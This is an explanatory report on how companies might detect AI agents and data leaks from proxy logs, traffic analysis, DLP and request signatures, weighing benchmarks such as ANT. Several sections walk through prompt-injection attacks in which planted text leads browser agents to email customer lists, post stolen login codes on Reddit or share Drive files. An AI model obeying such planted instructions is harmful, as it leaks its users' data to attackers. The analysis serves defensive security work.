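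The 2% row shows roughly where the scale starts, because a guess based on one or two domains still scored 0.345 and 0.410. Full page addresses, which a company obtains by decrypting traffic, improved the scores only modestly, and timing did not help at all. With 20 prompts, however, small differences may be due to chance. Shuffling the decoys in more thoroughly even appeared to help the attack, which is hard to explain except by chance.

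The closest thing to background traffic in the study was the decoys, which were other research tasks that the agent would run alongside the real one. They lowered the scores, but not to the level of the 2% row. On the clerk's laptop, the background traffic would instead come from email, news and half-finished purchases, which the researchers did not test. They assumed that the observer had the agent's whole session and only needed to filter out advertising hosts and very small packets.

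The evidence for inferring personal traits is weaker. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer 32 traits of each invented person from seven browsing sessions. For most of these people, 12 to 14 traits passed the researchers' threshold for a good match, and the often-quoted figure of 19 was the best case. The prompts had been written to reflect five chosen traits per person. The highest scores were for health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90), but most American adults have insurance and are not veterans, so guesses made without any traffic data would often be right too.

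An ordinary proxy log contains the host names this attack needs. However, GPT Researcher's domains came from the agent's own records, not from network traffic, so a proxy log might contain fewer of them. Research agents often search through services such as Tavily. If such a service returns a page's text directly, the agent may list a source that the laptop never contacted.

### Wide searches and short errands

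An agent that reads 70 sites in a few minutes may be detectable without machine learning. A company could flag any laptop that opens tunnels to more than 50 unrelated sites within five minutes. Some people would also trigger the rule, for example by reopening a browser with all of yesterday's tabs. Jeong and colleagues describe the agents' dense bursts as unlike human browsing, but they recorded no human browsing, so they cannot estimate the rule's false-alarm rate from their data.

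The rule would also miss agents that browse less. Jeong and colleagues had to instruct Browser Use and AutoGen to visit at least five pages, because the agents otherwise tended to answer from a quick search or the model's internal knowledge. Even with that instruction, the scores for recovering the purpose of a prompt were only 0.540 for Browser Use and 0.565 for AutoGen.

Developers also have a reason to make research agents less conspicuous. When Jeong and colleagues limited GPT Researcher to a tenth of its usual domains, a language model rated its reports 8.54, compared with 8.55 before. An agent that visited seven sites instead of 70 could save time and money, and its traffic would look much more like a person's.

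The clerk and the agent contact the same sites to order toner, so the list of domains is nearly useless for telling them apart. Only the pace of their requests can differ, and in the test by Kang and colleagues, timing was less reliable for identifying people than for identifying any other class.

### The search for a human baseline

Studies from 2026 use much larger datasets, but these still rarely include recorded human browsing. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez et al., 2026) covers 60,000 exchanges with ten language models and thousands of runs by teams of agents. From packet sizes, directions and timing, its classifier identified which of the ten models was in use with 97.7% accuracy, and which of ten types of task a team was doing with up to 90.7%. But the researchers ran the models on their own server, assumed that an observer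 could tell exactly where each exchange began and ended, and included no ordinary browsing. *ANT* (2026) also uses traffic already known to come from an agent, and tries to identify what the agent is doing.

*PersonaFingerprint* (2026) studies differences in how people browse, but language models produced its traffic. One model played a persona and gave commands to an agent that controlled a real browser. Classifiers could detect differences between 15 personas from encrypted packets on ten websites. The same software left different traces under different instructions, which makes a fixed "agent signature" less likely. A detector trained on one set of prompts might miss the same agent when an employee gives it different prompts.

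The networking company Cisco does have measurements from live networks. Cisco's *AI Impact on Wide Area Networks* (2026) compares connections to language models with ordinary web connections:

| | AI model connections | Ordinary web connections |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 1,292 ms | 643 ms |
| Median rate | 338 kbit/s | 3,803 kbit/s |
| Share that sent more than they received | About 9% | About 0.5% |

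The differences make sense because a model produces its answer piece by piece, so the data arrives slowly, and because prompts can be long. They would help a company find model-service traffic whose host name is hidden. However, a monitor that looked only for connections with more data sent than received would miss about 91% of the AI connections. The differences also do not distinguish a chat from an agent's work.

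Cisco also reports that an agent that consulted 44 sources for a company profile caused 450% more traffic than a person would on the same task. Cisco ran one example and does not describe how it measured the person's traffic. It may not have measured a person, because the agent's total of 26.8 megabytes is about 4.5 times the 5.9 megabytes of web content in Cisco's diagram. If Cisco used that content as the human baseline, the increase was about 350% rather than 450%, and the comparison includes no data on human behaviour.

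In *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class*, Nair and Kurup (2026) describe a router they designed to prioritize agents' traffic and check whether traffic marked as an agent's behaves like agent traffic. Their classifier has a "human" class, but a program generated the classifier's traffic from Cisco's statistics, so the experiment could not show whether real people and agents differ. It did show a weakness in timing evidence. One of the classifier's features was the regularity of the gaps between packets, measured as their standard deviation divided by their mean. This feature no longer separated agents from people once the researchers added realistic network delay. In a different test, the classifier caught all 20 impostors that sent bulk data but missed six that copied the agents' pattern.

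None of these studies includes recordings of people and agents doing the same tasks on the same laptops with other tabs open. A company could fill this gap by recording its own staff and agents under those conditions.

### Which records keep enough detail

Many companies could not apply AgentPrint's method to their existing records, because those records add up the packets that the method needs to examine separately. Besides proxy logs, companies often keep flow records, in which a router summarizes each connection with its addresses, ports and traffic totals. According to Nair and Kurup, a Cisco router by default closes a record after 15 seconds without traffic and reports a connection that stays busy only every 30 minutes. A three-minute conversation with a GPT could therefore end up as a single record, whereas AgentPrint would divide it into slices of a tenth of a second.

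| Record | Finest detail | Enough for AgentPrint? | Enough to recover a research prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy log without decryption | Host, duration and bytes per tunnel | No | Yes |
| Proxy log with decryption | Address, time and size of each request | No, because a long reply is one entry | Yes |
| Flow records with default timers | Totals per connection | No | Only if the IP addresses identify the sites |
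| Packet capture | Time, size and direction of each packet | Yes | Yes, if host names are readable |

Flow records collected between the laptops and a forward proxy are even less useful for this purpose, because they list the proxy as the destination of every connection.

A company could install sensors that time every packet. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, notes that this requires a capture point on the network path and a trained model for each agent and provider. It adds that the result is a probability, which does not identify the program or user that produced the traffic. The log of a proxy that requires a login could at least supply the user name.

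### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a company runs a detector on 10,000 sessions, 2% of them made by agents, and it catches 87% of the agent sessions. That recall is only a stand-in, since it is about the accuracy with which AgentPrint named the right GPT, which was a different task. Suppose the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human sessions. This false positive rate is an assumption, because none of these experiments measured it on ordinary office traffic.

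| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 174 | 26 | 200 |
| Human sessions | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All sessions | 664 | 9,336 | 10,000 |

Only 174 of the 664 alarms are correct, a precision of 26%, because there are 49 human sessions for every agent session. The detector is very good by the standards of this field. It flags 87% of agent sessions and 5% of human ones, which requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.82 between the two kinds of traffic.

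Precision changes quickly with both assumptions:

| Share of sessions by agents | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 174 | 490 | 26% |
| 2% | 1% | 174 | 98 | 64% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 174 | About 20 | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 1,740 | 400 | 81% |

If agents become common, the same detector will be much more useful. Until then, a company that wants nine out of ten alarms to be right needs a false positive rate of about 0.2%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, it would have to test the detector on about 1,500 independent human sessions with no false alarms, whereas the study by Kang and colleagues had 30 people.

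A precision of 26% is 13 times better than picking sessions at random, so such a detector could help a company decide which sessions to examine by other means, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. Repeated alarms can strengthen the case against an account that only an agent uses, as the earlier calculation for repeated sessions showed, but a busy employee will also trigger alarms by chance. At a false positive rate of 5%, someone who never uses an agent and has 20 sessions a week has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm in any given week, if the errors are independent.

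## Inferring purpose and data flow from requests to ordinary domains

Even if a detector correctly flags a session as run by an agent, the company still does not know whether confidential data leaked. To find out, it has to establish which site the laptop contacted, what the person or agent did there, what data left, and why. A proxy log usually shows only the site. An analyst can easily make the mistake of inferring the rest from it, for instance by assuming that a visit to an approved site was harmless.

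### Three events behind one log line

The clerk's company lets its staff use webmail at mail.example.com. It has also configured its proxy to count the bytes a laptop sends through each tunnel and to add that number to the end of the log line. One afternoon the log gains this entry (with invented values):

```
1796393112.630 184207 10.0.4.17 TCP_TUNNEL/200 612344 CONNECT mail.example.com:443 mkeller DIRECT/203.0.113.77 - 48210
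```

The laptop sent about 48 kB to a permitted host. At least three different events fit the line.

| | Clerk attaches a file | Agent sends a requested document | Agent obeys planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | mail.example.com | mail.example.com | mail.example.com |
| Action | Sends an email | Sends an email | Sends an email |
| Data | March invoice | March invoice | Customer list |
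| Reason | The clerk's own decision | The clerk's request | A stranger's text on a web page |

The last column shows a prompt injection. The clerk asked the agent to summarize a web page, and the page contained hidden instructions to email the customer list to an outside address. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that this can work because language models cannot reliably distinguish data from instructions, so any tool that loads a web page or file into the conversation can bring in an attacker's instructions.

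In both agent versions, some data had probably left the company before the email went out, because the agent sends the relevant text to its model to write the message. Trail of Bits points out that if another company runs the model, that company also receives data from the sites the user has open. An analyst who looks only at the webmail line in the log would miss this transfer, which appears on the line for the model service.

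### What size, timing and reputation add

The byte count sets an upper limit on how much data left through the tunnel, so 48 kB could not have included a two-gigabyte database. But 48 kB could hold a thousand customer records of 48 bytes each, and a password needs only a dozen bytes or so. The count also includes request headers, automatically saved drafts and the site's own usage reports, so the attachment may have been much smaller than 48 kB, or there may have been none.

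Some leaks need almost no upload. SecurityWeek describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity in which an attacker took control of Anthropic's Claude in a user's browser and could share every file in the user's Google Drive with an outside account. The browser only has to send Google a request to change the files' sharing permissions. The attacker can then download the files from Google's servers without them ever crossing the user's corporate network.

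Timing can narrow down what the user or agent did. A packet sensor could distinguish a single 48 kB burst, which suggests an attachment or a long pasted text, from many small requests spread over three minutes. Model-service traffic just before the burst makes an agent more likely. Timing doesn't show why the data was uploaded, however, because a legitimate task can involve the same hosts in the same order as an attack. In an example from Lee (2026), an agent reads an article in one tab, sends the text to an outside model to compose an email, and submits the email through Gmail. A hijacked agent would also read a page, consult its model and open the webmail site.

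Evidence about who initiated an upload can add little to what an analyst knows about its purpose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people made 940 of 1,000 such uploads, agents made 59 at a user's request, and an agent made one because of planted instructions. Suppose also that model-service traffic came just before all the agents' uploads and a tenth of the people's. If the analyst keeps only uploads with that traffic, 154 remain, 94 from people and 60 from agents. The chance that a given upload came from an agent has risen from 6% to 39%, but the chance that planted instructions caused it is still only 0.6%.

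The proxy log does not contain the clerk's instructions to the agent. An analyst who knew them could do better, since an agent asked to summarize a web page has no obvious reason to send an email.

Domain reputation rates a site on evidence such as its age, its category and any history of spreading malware. It can help when data goes directly to an attacker's site. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, a calendar invitation with planted instructions led Perplexity's Comet browser to open files on the user's computer and send their contents to a website the attacker controlled. A proxy that blocked new or unrated domains might well have stopped this without decrypting anything. The webmail host, however, has a good rating because a reputable company runs it, and the rating doesn't show who receives a particular email.

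The planted instructions can also come from a site that raises no suspicion. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which an automated attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Because the instructions arrived in the same mailbox that sent the letter, a log of the attack could show only the hosts of the mail service and the model.

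### A benchmark of 3,114 agent runs

*ANT*, a dataset and benchmark from October 2026, is the most direct test of how much purpose an observer can infer from encrypted traffic. It contains 3,114 recorded runs of 20 tasks, performed by agents in five configurations, all built on command-line tools for programmers (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code). Seventeen tasks were legitimate, such as fixing software bugs, checking scientific claims and using a browser to shop or post in a forum. The other three were misuse: writing attack code, escaping from a restricted Python environment, and breaking into a deliberately vulnerable web application.

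They then tried 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on the recordings. They masked IP addresses and other identifying fields so that a method could not score well just by recognizing a server, which left mainly the sizes, directions and times of packets to work from. A company's monitor would normally have host names too, and could do better than these methods when tasks involve different sites, but host names would not help distinguish two emails sent through the same webmail service.

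In the risk test, each method labeled runs as benign or malicious. All 13 methods reached an accuracy of at least 0.90, but the test set held 189 benign runs and only 20 malicious ones, so a program that always answered "benign" would score 0.904. The published scores for eight of the methods convert to the following counts.

| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs found, of 20 | False alarms, of 189 |
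|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 0.904 | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | 0.904 | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 0.923 | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC and NetMamba | 0.928 | 5 each | 0 |
| TFusion and TrafficFormer | 0.933 | 6 each | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.976 | 17 | 2 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.981 | At least 16 | At most 4 |

AWF did no better than a program that never raises an alarm. Seven of the 13 methods missed more than half of the malicious runs (recall below 0.5).

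Detection depended heavily on the type of misuse. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer detected nearly all the attacks on the web application but no cases of malicious code generation or sandbox escape. An agent that scans a website and tries attacks on it sends unusual traffic, whereas one that writes harmful code exchanges text with its model much as it would for harmless code, and the harmful content is encrypted. The webmail upload is more like the code generation than the web attack, because an invoice and a customer list of the same size produce nearly the same packets.

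Encryption does not always hide a harmful purpose from traffic analysis. Tik-Tok made only four mistakes in 209 runs and was one of four methods that did relatively well on all three kinds of misuse. *ANT* suggests that even malicious coding leaves traces, such as repeated attempts to get around restrictions and extra calls to the model. Tik-Tok and Deep Fingerprinting also had more information, because they take in a run's packets in order, while the five methods that raised no false alarms judge each connection separately and then combine the results. This cannot fully explain their better performance, since AWF also takes in a run's packets in order and found only three malicious runs.

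How well this success would transfer to a company is uncertain. Deep Fingerprinting's recall of 85% was measured on only 20 malicious runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The 3,114 runs covered only 659 distinct problems, and the researchers split the runs between training and testing at random within each task, so a method may have been tested on problems that were also in its training data. Every malicious run came from one of three known tasks. A method could succeed by recognizing those tasks or their isolated environments, and might then fail on a new attack.

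Real misuse is also likely to be much rarer than one run in ten. If 100 of 100,000 runs were malicious, only about 7% of the runs flagged at Deep Fingerprinting's error rates would be malicious.

These results do not show whether a human or an agent started a request, because the dataset has no human class. They also do not address prompt injection, because in the malicious runs the agent's user had set a harmful task, whereas the clerk in the webmail example asked for something harmless.

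### Telling one legitimate task from another

A second test in *ANT* measured how well methods could identify the type of work an agent was doing: producing code and data, answering general questions, assessing scientific evidence, operating applications, or misuse. Accuracy ranged from 0.431 to 0.727, compared with 0.344 for always guessing the most common type, so the traffic contains a fair amount of information about purpose at this level. But the methods often confused general and scientific questions, which both involve searching, reading and writing an answer. Across all 13 methods, 35.1% of the scientific runs were classified as general and 22.8% of the general runs as scientific.

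Traffic to the model service alone was more informative than the whole recording. Retraining eight of the methods on only the calls to the model raised average accuracy by 5.56 percentage points, while leaving those calls out lowered it by 4.31 points. Pouryousef and colleagues likewise identified types of task from model traffic.

Encrypted model traffic can reveal some of its subject matter. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes an attack by Weiss and colleagues on assistants that send their answers piece by piece. The size of each encrypted packet reveals the length of the next piece of text, and the attackers used those lengths to reconstruct 27% of the responses and infer the topic of 53%. A company could in principle use this method to learn that an agent was dealing with payroll. Providers can make the attack harder by padding the packets or sending several pieces at once. A proxy log with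 only one total per tunnel also lacks the detail the attack needs.

Identifying an agent's actions proved harder. The researchers divided each run into steps, such as a search, a page fetch or the writing of code, and sorted the steps into 47 groups. They then tested eight methods of identifying the group from the traffic of a single step. The methods were right 35.5% to 46.2% of the time, compared with 25% for always answering "search". The ten most frequent groups accounted for more than nine in ten of the correct answers. The researchers also used the agent's own logs to determine when each step began, information that a network monitor lacks.

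Sometimes an agent's action does not appear as a separate connection. When Claude Code searches the web, it sends the search to the servers behind its model, so the traffic looks like any other exchange with the model. When it fetches a page, however, the laptop itself looks up the site's name and downloads the page. A company that counted an agent's searches from a list of the sites the laptop contacted would therefore get the number wrong.

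### What decryption and content scanning add

Data loss prevention, or DLP, means scanning content for sensitive data, such as card numbers, certain keywords or passages from documents that a company has marked as confidential. On the network, a DLP scanner needs the decrypted traffic. For the webmail upload, it might receive this (again with invented values):

| Field | Decrypted value |
|---|---|
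| Request | POST /compose/send |
| Recipient | j.marsh@partners.example |
| Attachment | customers-q3.csv, 46 kB |
| Scanner's result | 912 names with email addresses |

The company now knows what happened and what data left. It can tell the customer list from the invoice, check whether the recipient is its accountant, and block the message before it goes out. If the company mainly wants to keep the list from leaking, this may be enough, and it matters little whether a person or an agent sent the message.

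A scanner that looks for known patterns may miss a password-protected archive or data that looks too ordinary to be a secret. It may also miss text that an agent has reworded or encoded, which the agent can easily do if the planted instructions ask for it.

The proxy's record of the upload still doesn't show why the list was sent. The clerk might have sent it deliberately to a partner or a competitor, or an agent might have sent it for the clerk or for an attacker. The answer may be in the exchange between the agent and its model, if the proxy also decrypts and stores that traffic. The stored text would be close to proof of prompt injection if it contained the clerk's request ("Summarize this page"), a passage from the page that tells the assistant to email the customer list, and then the model's command to open the webmail site.

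A company could instead scan the pages and emails that its agents read for planted instructions. But OpenAI says in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that filters placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch well-developed attacks, because detecting one is like trying to spot a lie without knowing the context. The paper reproduces one such attack, an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025 and that worked half the time in testing. It reads like an ordinary follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, and it asks the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system".

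### A login code posted on Reddit

A demonstrated attack on Perplexity's Comet shows what a company's log would contain. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib discovered the attack at Brave, which makes a competing browser, and published it in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025. They hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user opened the post and clicked the button that asks Comet for a summary, the agent followed the hidden instructions without further input.

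| Step | Site contacted | Ordinary activity with the same site |
|---|---|---|
| The user opens the post and asks for a summary | Reddit and Perplexity | Reading a discussion with an assistant's help |
| The agent reads the user's email address from an account page | Perplexity | Checking account settings |
| The agent starts a login, and Perplexity emails a one-time code | Perplexity, with a dot added after the name | Signing in |
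| The agent reads the code in the user's mailbox | Gmail | Reading email |
| The agent posts the address and the code as a reply to the comment | Reddit | Writing a comment |

With the address and the code, the attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account. The sites involved were all well known and none belonged to the attacker, who only needed to comment on Reddit and read the replies.

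A proxy log of the attack would list tunnels to three familiar companies. The stolen data was a few dozen bytes, far too little to stand out in the byte total for a Reddit tunnel. If the tunnel from the original visit was still open, the log would have no separate entry for the reply.

The log might contain one oddity, a dot at the end of the Perplexity domain name the agent used. The dotted name reaches the same site but counts as a different domain, which let the attack get around the existing login. If the browser kept the dot in its CONNECT request and the proxy recorded it, an analyst could have searched for it, since people rarely type one. A passive sensor would not record the dot, because the SNI format omits it. The dot is specific to this attack, so searching for it would not help detect the next one.

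Decryption would have revealed the text of the reply, but a DLP scanner would have found only an email address and a short code, which both appear in many harmless messages. The exchange with the model would have been more useful, because it should contain the comment's hidden instructions. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend that browsers check each action an agent proposes against what the user asked for. An investigator could apply the same test to the stored exchange and see that requesting a login code has no place in summarizing a Reddit thread.

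Perplexity issued a first fix two days after the report and another before publication, though the researchers later added that the problem was not fully solved. Newer agents are harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with the previous version. Attackers adapt, however, and even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%.

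Better resistance to injection makes planted instructions a less likely explanation for any given upload. But a successful attack is no easier to recognize in a log, and the agents still have broad access to other sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) used the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, since discontinued, to steal data from one site through another. They found that the conditions for the same theft also exist in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet if an injection gets through.

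### Why an allowlist does not settle data flow

With an allowlist, the proxy lets laptops reach only the listed sites. This protects against some of these attacks. In the demonstration that SecurityWeek described, one script copied the user's inbox to the attacker's server. A strict allowlist would have blocked that connection and also stopped Comet from sending local files to the attacker's website.

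An allowlist controls which servers a laptop can reach, but many permitted servers pass content on to other people. Webmail can deliver to any address, Google Drive can share a file with any account, and Reddit publishes comments for everyone to read. In 2026, Zenity tricked Atlas into messaging dozens of a user's WhatsApp contacts, according to The Indian Express's *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026). A company that permits these services for normal work also permits the connections that such attacks use.

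OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives another reason why lists of trusted sites fall short. Many legitimate sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so an agent can end up on an attacker's page if only the first site is checked. This matters less for a company's forward proxy than for a check built into the agent, because a local browser must request a tunnel from the proxy to reach the next host, and the proxy can deny the request. The company can't block the redirect this way when the agent runs in the cloud.

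Data can also leave without anything that looks like an upload. As OpenAI explains, an attacker can get an agent to load a URL that contains private data, such as an email address or the title of a document. Websites routinely log the URLs that visitors request, so anyone who can read the site's logs receives the data. The URL may be for an image that loads in the background. In an encrypted tunnel, the proxy can read only the host name, and the extra characters are too few to stand out in the byte count. The host may also be on the allowlist, if the attacker has an account with a permitted service that reports page requests to its customers.

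OpenAI handles this problem by checking the complete address. ChatGPT's agent may load a page or image automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. Otherwise the agent has to look for another source or the user gets a warning. A company could copy this rule only where it decrypts traffic. Even there, the rule would raise warnings throughout a clerk's day, because inboxes, baskets and billing pages have private addresses that a public crawler never records. It also would not help with the 48 kB upload, because a webmail site can use the same address whether it is sending the invoice or the customer list.

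## What websites and network operators report from live traffic

Researchers who test fingerprints and timing run the agents themselves, so they know which visits an agent made. Security companies that protect websites study agents already in public use. They have far more traffic, but they usually have to infer which of it comes from agents, and they sell products meant to do this. They also record traffic as it arrives at a website, whereas an employer records it as it leaves the office.

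### A browser update at a telecom carrier

Cequence (2026), which sells protection for applications and AI agents, reported a new stream of automated traffic on the websites of a large telecom carrier. The traffic appeared the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal AI agent in September 2026. It grew from roughly 100 requests a day to 19,000 to 32,000 within three weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*.

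The visitors signed in as customers and passed multi-factor authentication. They reviewed bills, checked whether old phones qualified for a trade-in and put devices in shopping carts. Their requests were labeled as coming from an ordinary desktop browser. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of these transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

A browser update gave the stream away. When a new version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it. In the suspicious stream, the new version's share rose from almost nothing to around 98% in about 48 hours. (Cequence's press release confirms the growth and the sign-ins, while the figures for the update come from Help Net Security.)

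People's browsers update at different times because some laptops are off and some users put off restarting. Suppose, to simplify, that ten customers' browsers each update at a random moment within the two weeks. If we divide the two weeks into seven 48-hour periods, the chance that all ten update in the same period is (1/7)^9, or about 1 in 40 million. When thousands of requests a day on behalf of many customers switch version together, one operator almost certainly manages the browsers. The same switch in a single laptop's traffic isn't evidence of this, because all of that traffic moves to the new version at once when the browser restarts.

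The update is strong evidence of a managed fleet but weaker evidence of AI, because a company running fixed scripts in a thousand cloud browsers would produce the same jump. The launch date and the variety of tasks make a personal agent the more likely explanation. Cequence also had to separate the stream from the customers' own visits, perhaps by network address, before it could calculate the 98%, so the update may have confirmed an existing suspicion.

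Cequence did not name the agent, but Meta's Muse fits the description. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta announced Muse on September 8 and runs it on virtual machines in its own cloud with a built-in browser. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* lists Muse among six agent types that appeared in Cequence's data between September 25 and October 7, more than two weeks after the launch, which fits less well. Cequence may have needed that time to recognize Muse, or the carrier's visitor may have been another product.

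### The same clue on an office network

The clerk's employer could not repeat the carrier's observation. A cloud browser's requests never reach the company's proxy. A local agent's requests do, but the agent runs in the clerk's Chrome, so the browser version changes for both at the same restart.

Many companies also push browser updates to all their laptops at once. Their staff could then reach 98% adoption within 48 hours without using any agents, and a rule copied from the carrier would flag the whole office. The company would also need to decrypt the traffic to read the browser version in the User-Agent header, because a new release does not always change the TLS fingerprint.

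A company that knows its own update schedule could instead search decrypted traffic for browser versions that don't match it. Automation frameworks often include their own copy of Chromium, which may stay on an old version until a developer replaces it. A mismatched version could reveal the browser behind svc-purchasing, or a second browser on the clerk's laptop. The company would still have to find out whether a language model or a fixed script controls that browser.

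### Undeclared agents in shops and banks

Maynard, a security strategist at Akamai, which sells bot detection to websites, called such visitors "silent agents" in October 2026. The term means automation that works through an ordinary browser or customer session and offers no identity that a site can verify. Maynard's examples include Muse and Instinct. Instinct keeps a permanent desktop in the cloud and operates it with the user's stored email and payment credentials. Both agents send a User-Agent header that names a browser.

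Maynard recounts that Amazon cut Muse off on September 20 and that JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on October 13. Citi, Schwab and Bank of America imposed similar restrictions within a week. Shoppers have complained that their agents could not finish a purchase, usually because a site's defenses had scored the visit as automated without singling out that agent.

These blocks are evidence that websites can tell at least some undeclared agents from people. Amazon recognizes Muse well enough to notify shoppers when Muse tries to buy something on their accounts. But Muse browses for many customers from Meta's cloud, so Amazon may be relying on clues, such as data-center addresses, that an agent on the clerk's laptop would not provide.

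Banks face a harder problem when an agent works inside a customer's account with credentials the customer gave it. They say they cannot tell whether the customer directed a particular action. Maynard calls this a real gap that banks cannot close by buying better detection, even though Akamai sells detection. Maynard recommends deciding action by action what automated visitors may do, an approach in which Akamai also has an interest. Employers have the same difficulty when a local agent uses an employee's login.

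Cloudflare has measured behavior on many more sites with Precursor, a system that adds a script to customers' pages and evaluates visitors throughout a session. Lee and Elmore counted 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones, Cloudflare's term for the domains it manages. They did not report how often control passes between a person and an agent, and they described no check against sessions they knew a person or an agent had started. A company could repeat the measurement from its proxy only if the proxy decrypted the script's reports to Cloudflare and the company could decode them.

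Nobody knows how many agents these companies miss. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026) covers a report by Thales, another seller of bot protection, which classed 53% of the traffic it observed in 2025 as automated. Thales could identify an AI client only if the client declared itself or Thales detected it. The 53% also includes crawlers and attack programs that no office worker started, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many of an employer's own sessions come from agents.

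### 414,210 visits under Google's name

Some bots pretend to be AI agents. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name Google-Agent, which Google's agent uses. All of them went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. Cequence concluded that attackers were testing stolen passwords in bulk and said that Google was not involved.

Cequence identified this attack from the visitors' behavior. A real agent would sometimes open a product page, and some of its customers' passwords would work. This is convincing evidence that the visits as a group were an attack, but it does not show what kind of program made them.

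Cequence counted 281,627 genuine agent visits across five industries that week. Even if every genuine visit had carried an agent's name, about 60% of the named visits in the two groups combined would have been false. That share comes from one attack on one site and could be quite different in another week, but it shows that a name in a header is weak evidence that a visit came from the named agent.

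The problem extends beyond one marketplace. Between May 16 and November 15, Cequence blocked 37,917 visits in which bots used AI agents' names while probing for configuration files, keys and administrators' consoles. The daily number rose from fewer than 30 in May to a peak of about 1,450 in mid-October. Radware, which also sells bot protection, had earlier reported malicious bots posing as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* explains that a site that wants agents to book hotels or buy tickets has to let them submit forms, which gives impostors the same access. Attackers can also imitate whichever agent is easiest to fake.

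A company's outgoing proxy would record these attacks only if they came from the company's own machines. If malware on the clerk's laptop sent such requests, the company could read the false name and the repeated failed logins only if it used TLS inspection. If it then took an agent's name in a decrypted header as proof, it would label the malware as an AI assistant, so the name should prompt further checks.

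### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets websites check such names. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), by a Cloudflare engineer and a Google engineer, describes how software can sign its web requests. The agent's provider creates signatures with a private key that it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key on its website so that anyone can check the signatures.

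Suppose a cloud agent from assistant.example opens the toner page. Its request could contain these headers (with invented and shortened values):

```
GET /toner/tn-24 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example.com
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796389300;expires=1796389600;
                 keyid="ba3e64";tag="web-bot-auth"
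Signature: sig1=:kJ7xQ2:
```

Signature-Agent gives the website where the provider publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, here the shop's host name (called @authority) and the Signature-Agent value. It also gives the times when the signature becomes valid and expires, and a short identifier for the key. The Signature header holds the signature itself.

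The shop checks the request as follows:

1. It reads the Signature-Agent address and fetches the provider's list of public keys over TLS, unless it has a stored copy.
2. It finds the key that matches the identifier in the request.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the headers it actually received.
4. It uses the public key to check that the signature fits that text, and it checks that the signature has not expired.

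Changing the host name or the Signature-Agent value invalidates the signature. An attacker can still write "Google-Agent" in a User-Agent header, but cannot produce a valid signature for Google's address without the private key that matches a public key Google publishes there. If Google signs every genuine visit, the marketplace could therefore have rejected the 414,210 visits as soon as they arrived.

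A valid signature proves that someone holding one of the provider's keys signed the listed parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. The proposal also does not authenticate human users, and by its definition the "user" behind an agent may be another computer system.

In the example, the signature covers the host but not the page or the method, so anyone who obtained the headers could attach them to a different request to the same shop until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and they let an agent sign the method and the page's path too. To protect the contents of an order, the agent must also add and sign a digest, a short summary of the request's body. Without one, the signature would remain valid if somebody changed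 the order from one cartridge to a hundred.

A signature also does not show that a language model chose the click. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, point out that a fixed script can use an authenticated agent identity too. They propose testing for a model by asking a question about a generated passage, which should be easy for a language model and hard for a simple script. Eight models answered with 96.5% accuracy overall and used an average of 1,647 tokens, the pieces of text that models process. People can answer such questions as well, so the test cannot distinguish a person from an agent acting for them.

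### What a company's proxy could do with a signature

The signature travels in the HTTP headers, which TLS encrypts, so a proxy that only relays tunnels cannot tell a signed request from an unsigned one. A proxy that inspects TLS could read the signature, fetch the provider's public keys and check it as the shop does. The shop could still check it afterwards, because decryption and re-encryption leave the signed headers unchanged.

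| Agent's browser | Signs its requests? | Proxy without decryption | Proxy with TLS inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
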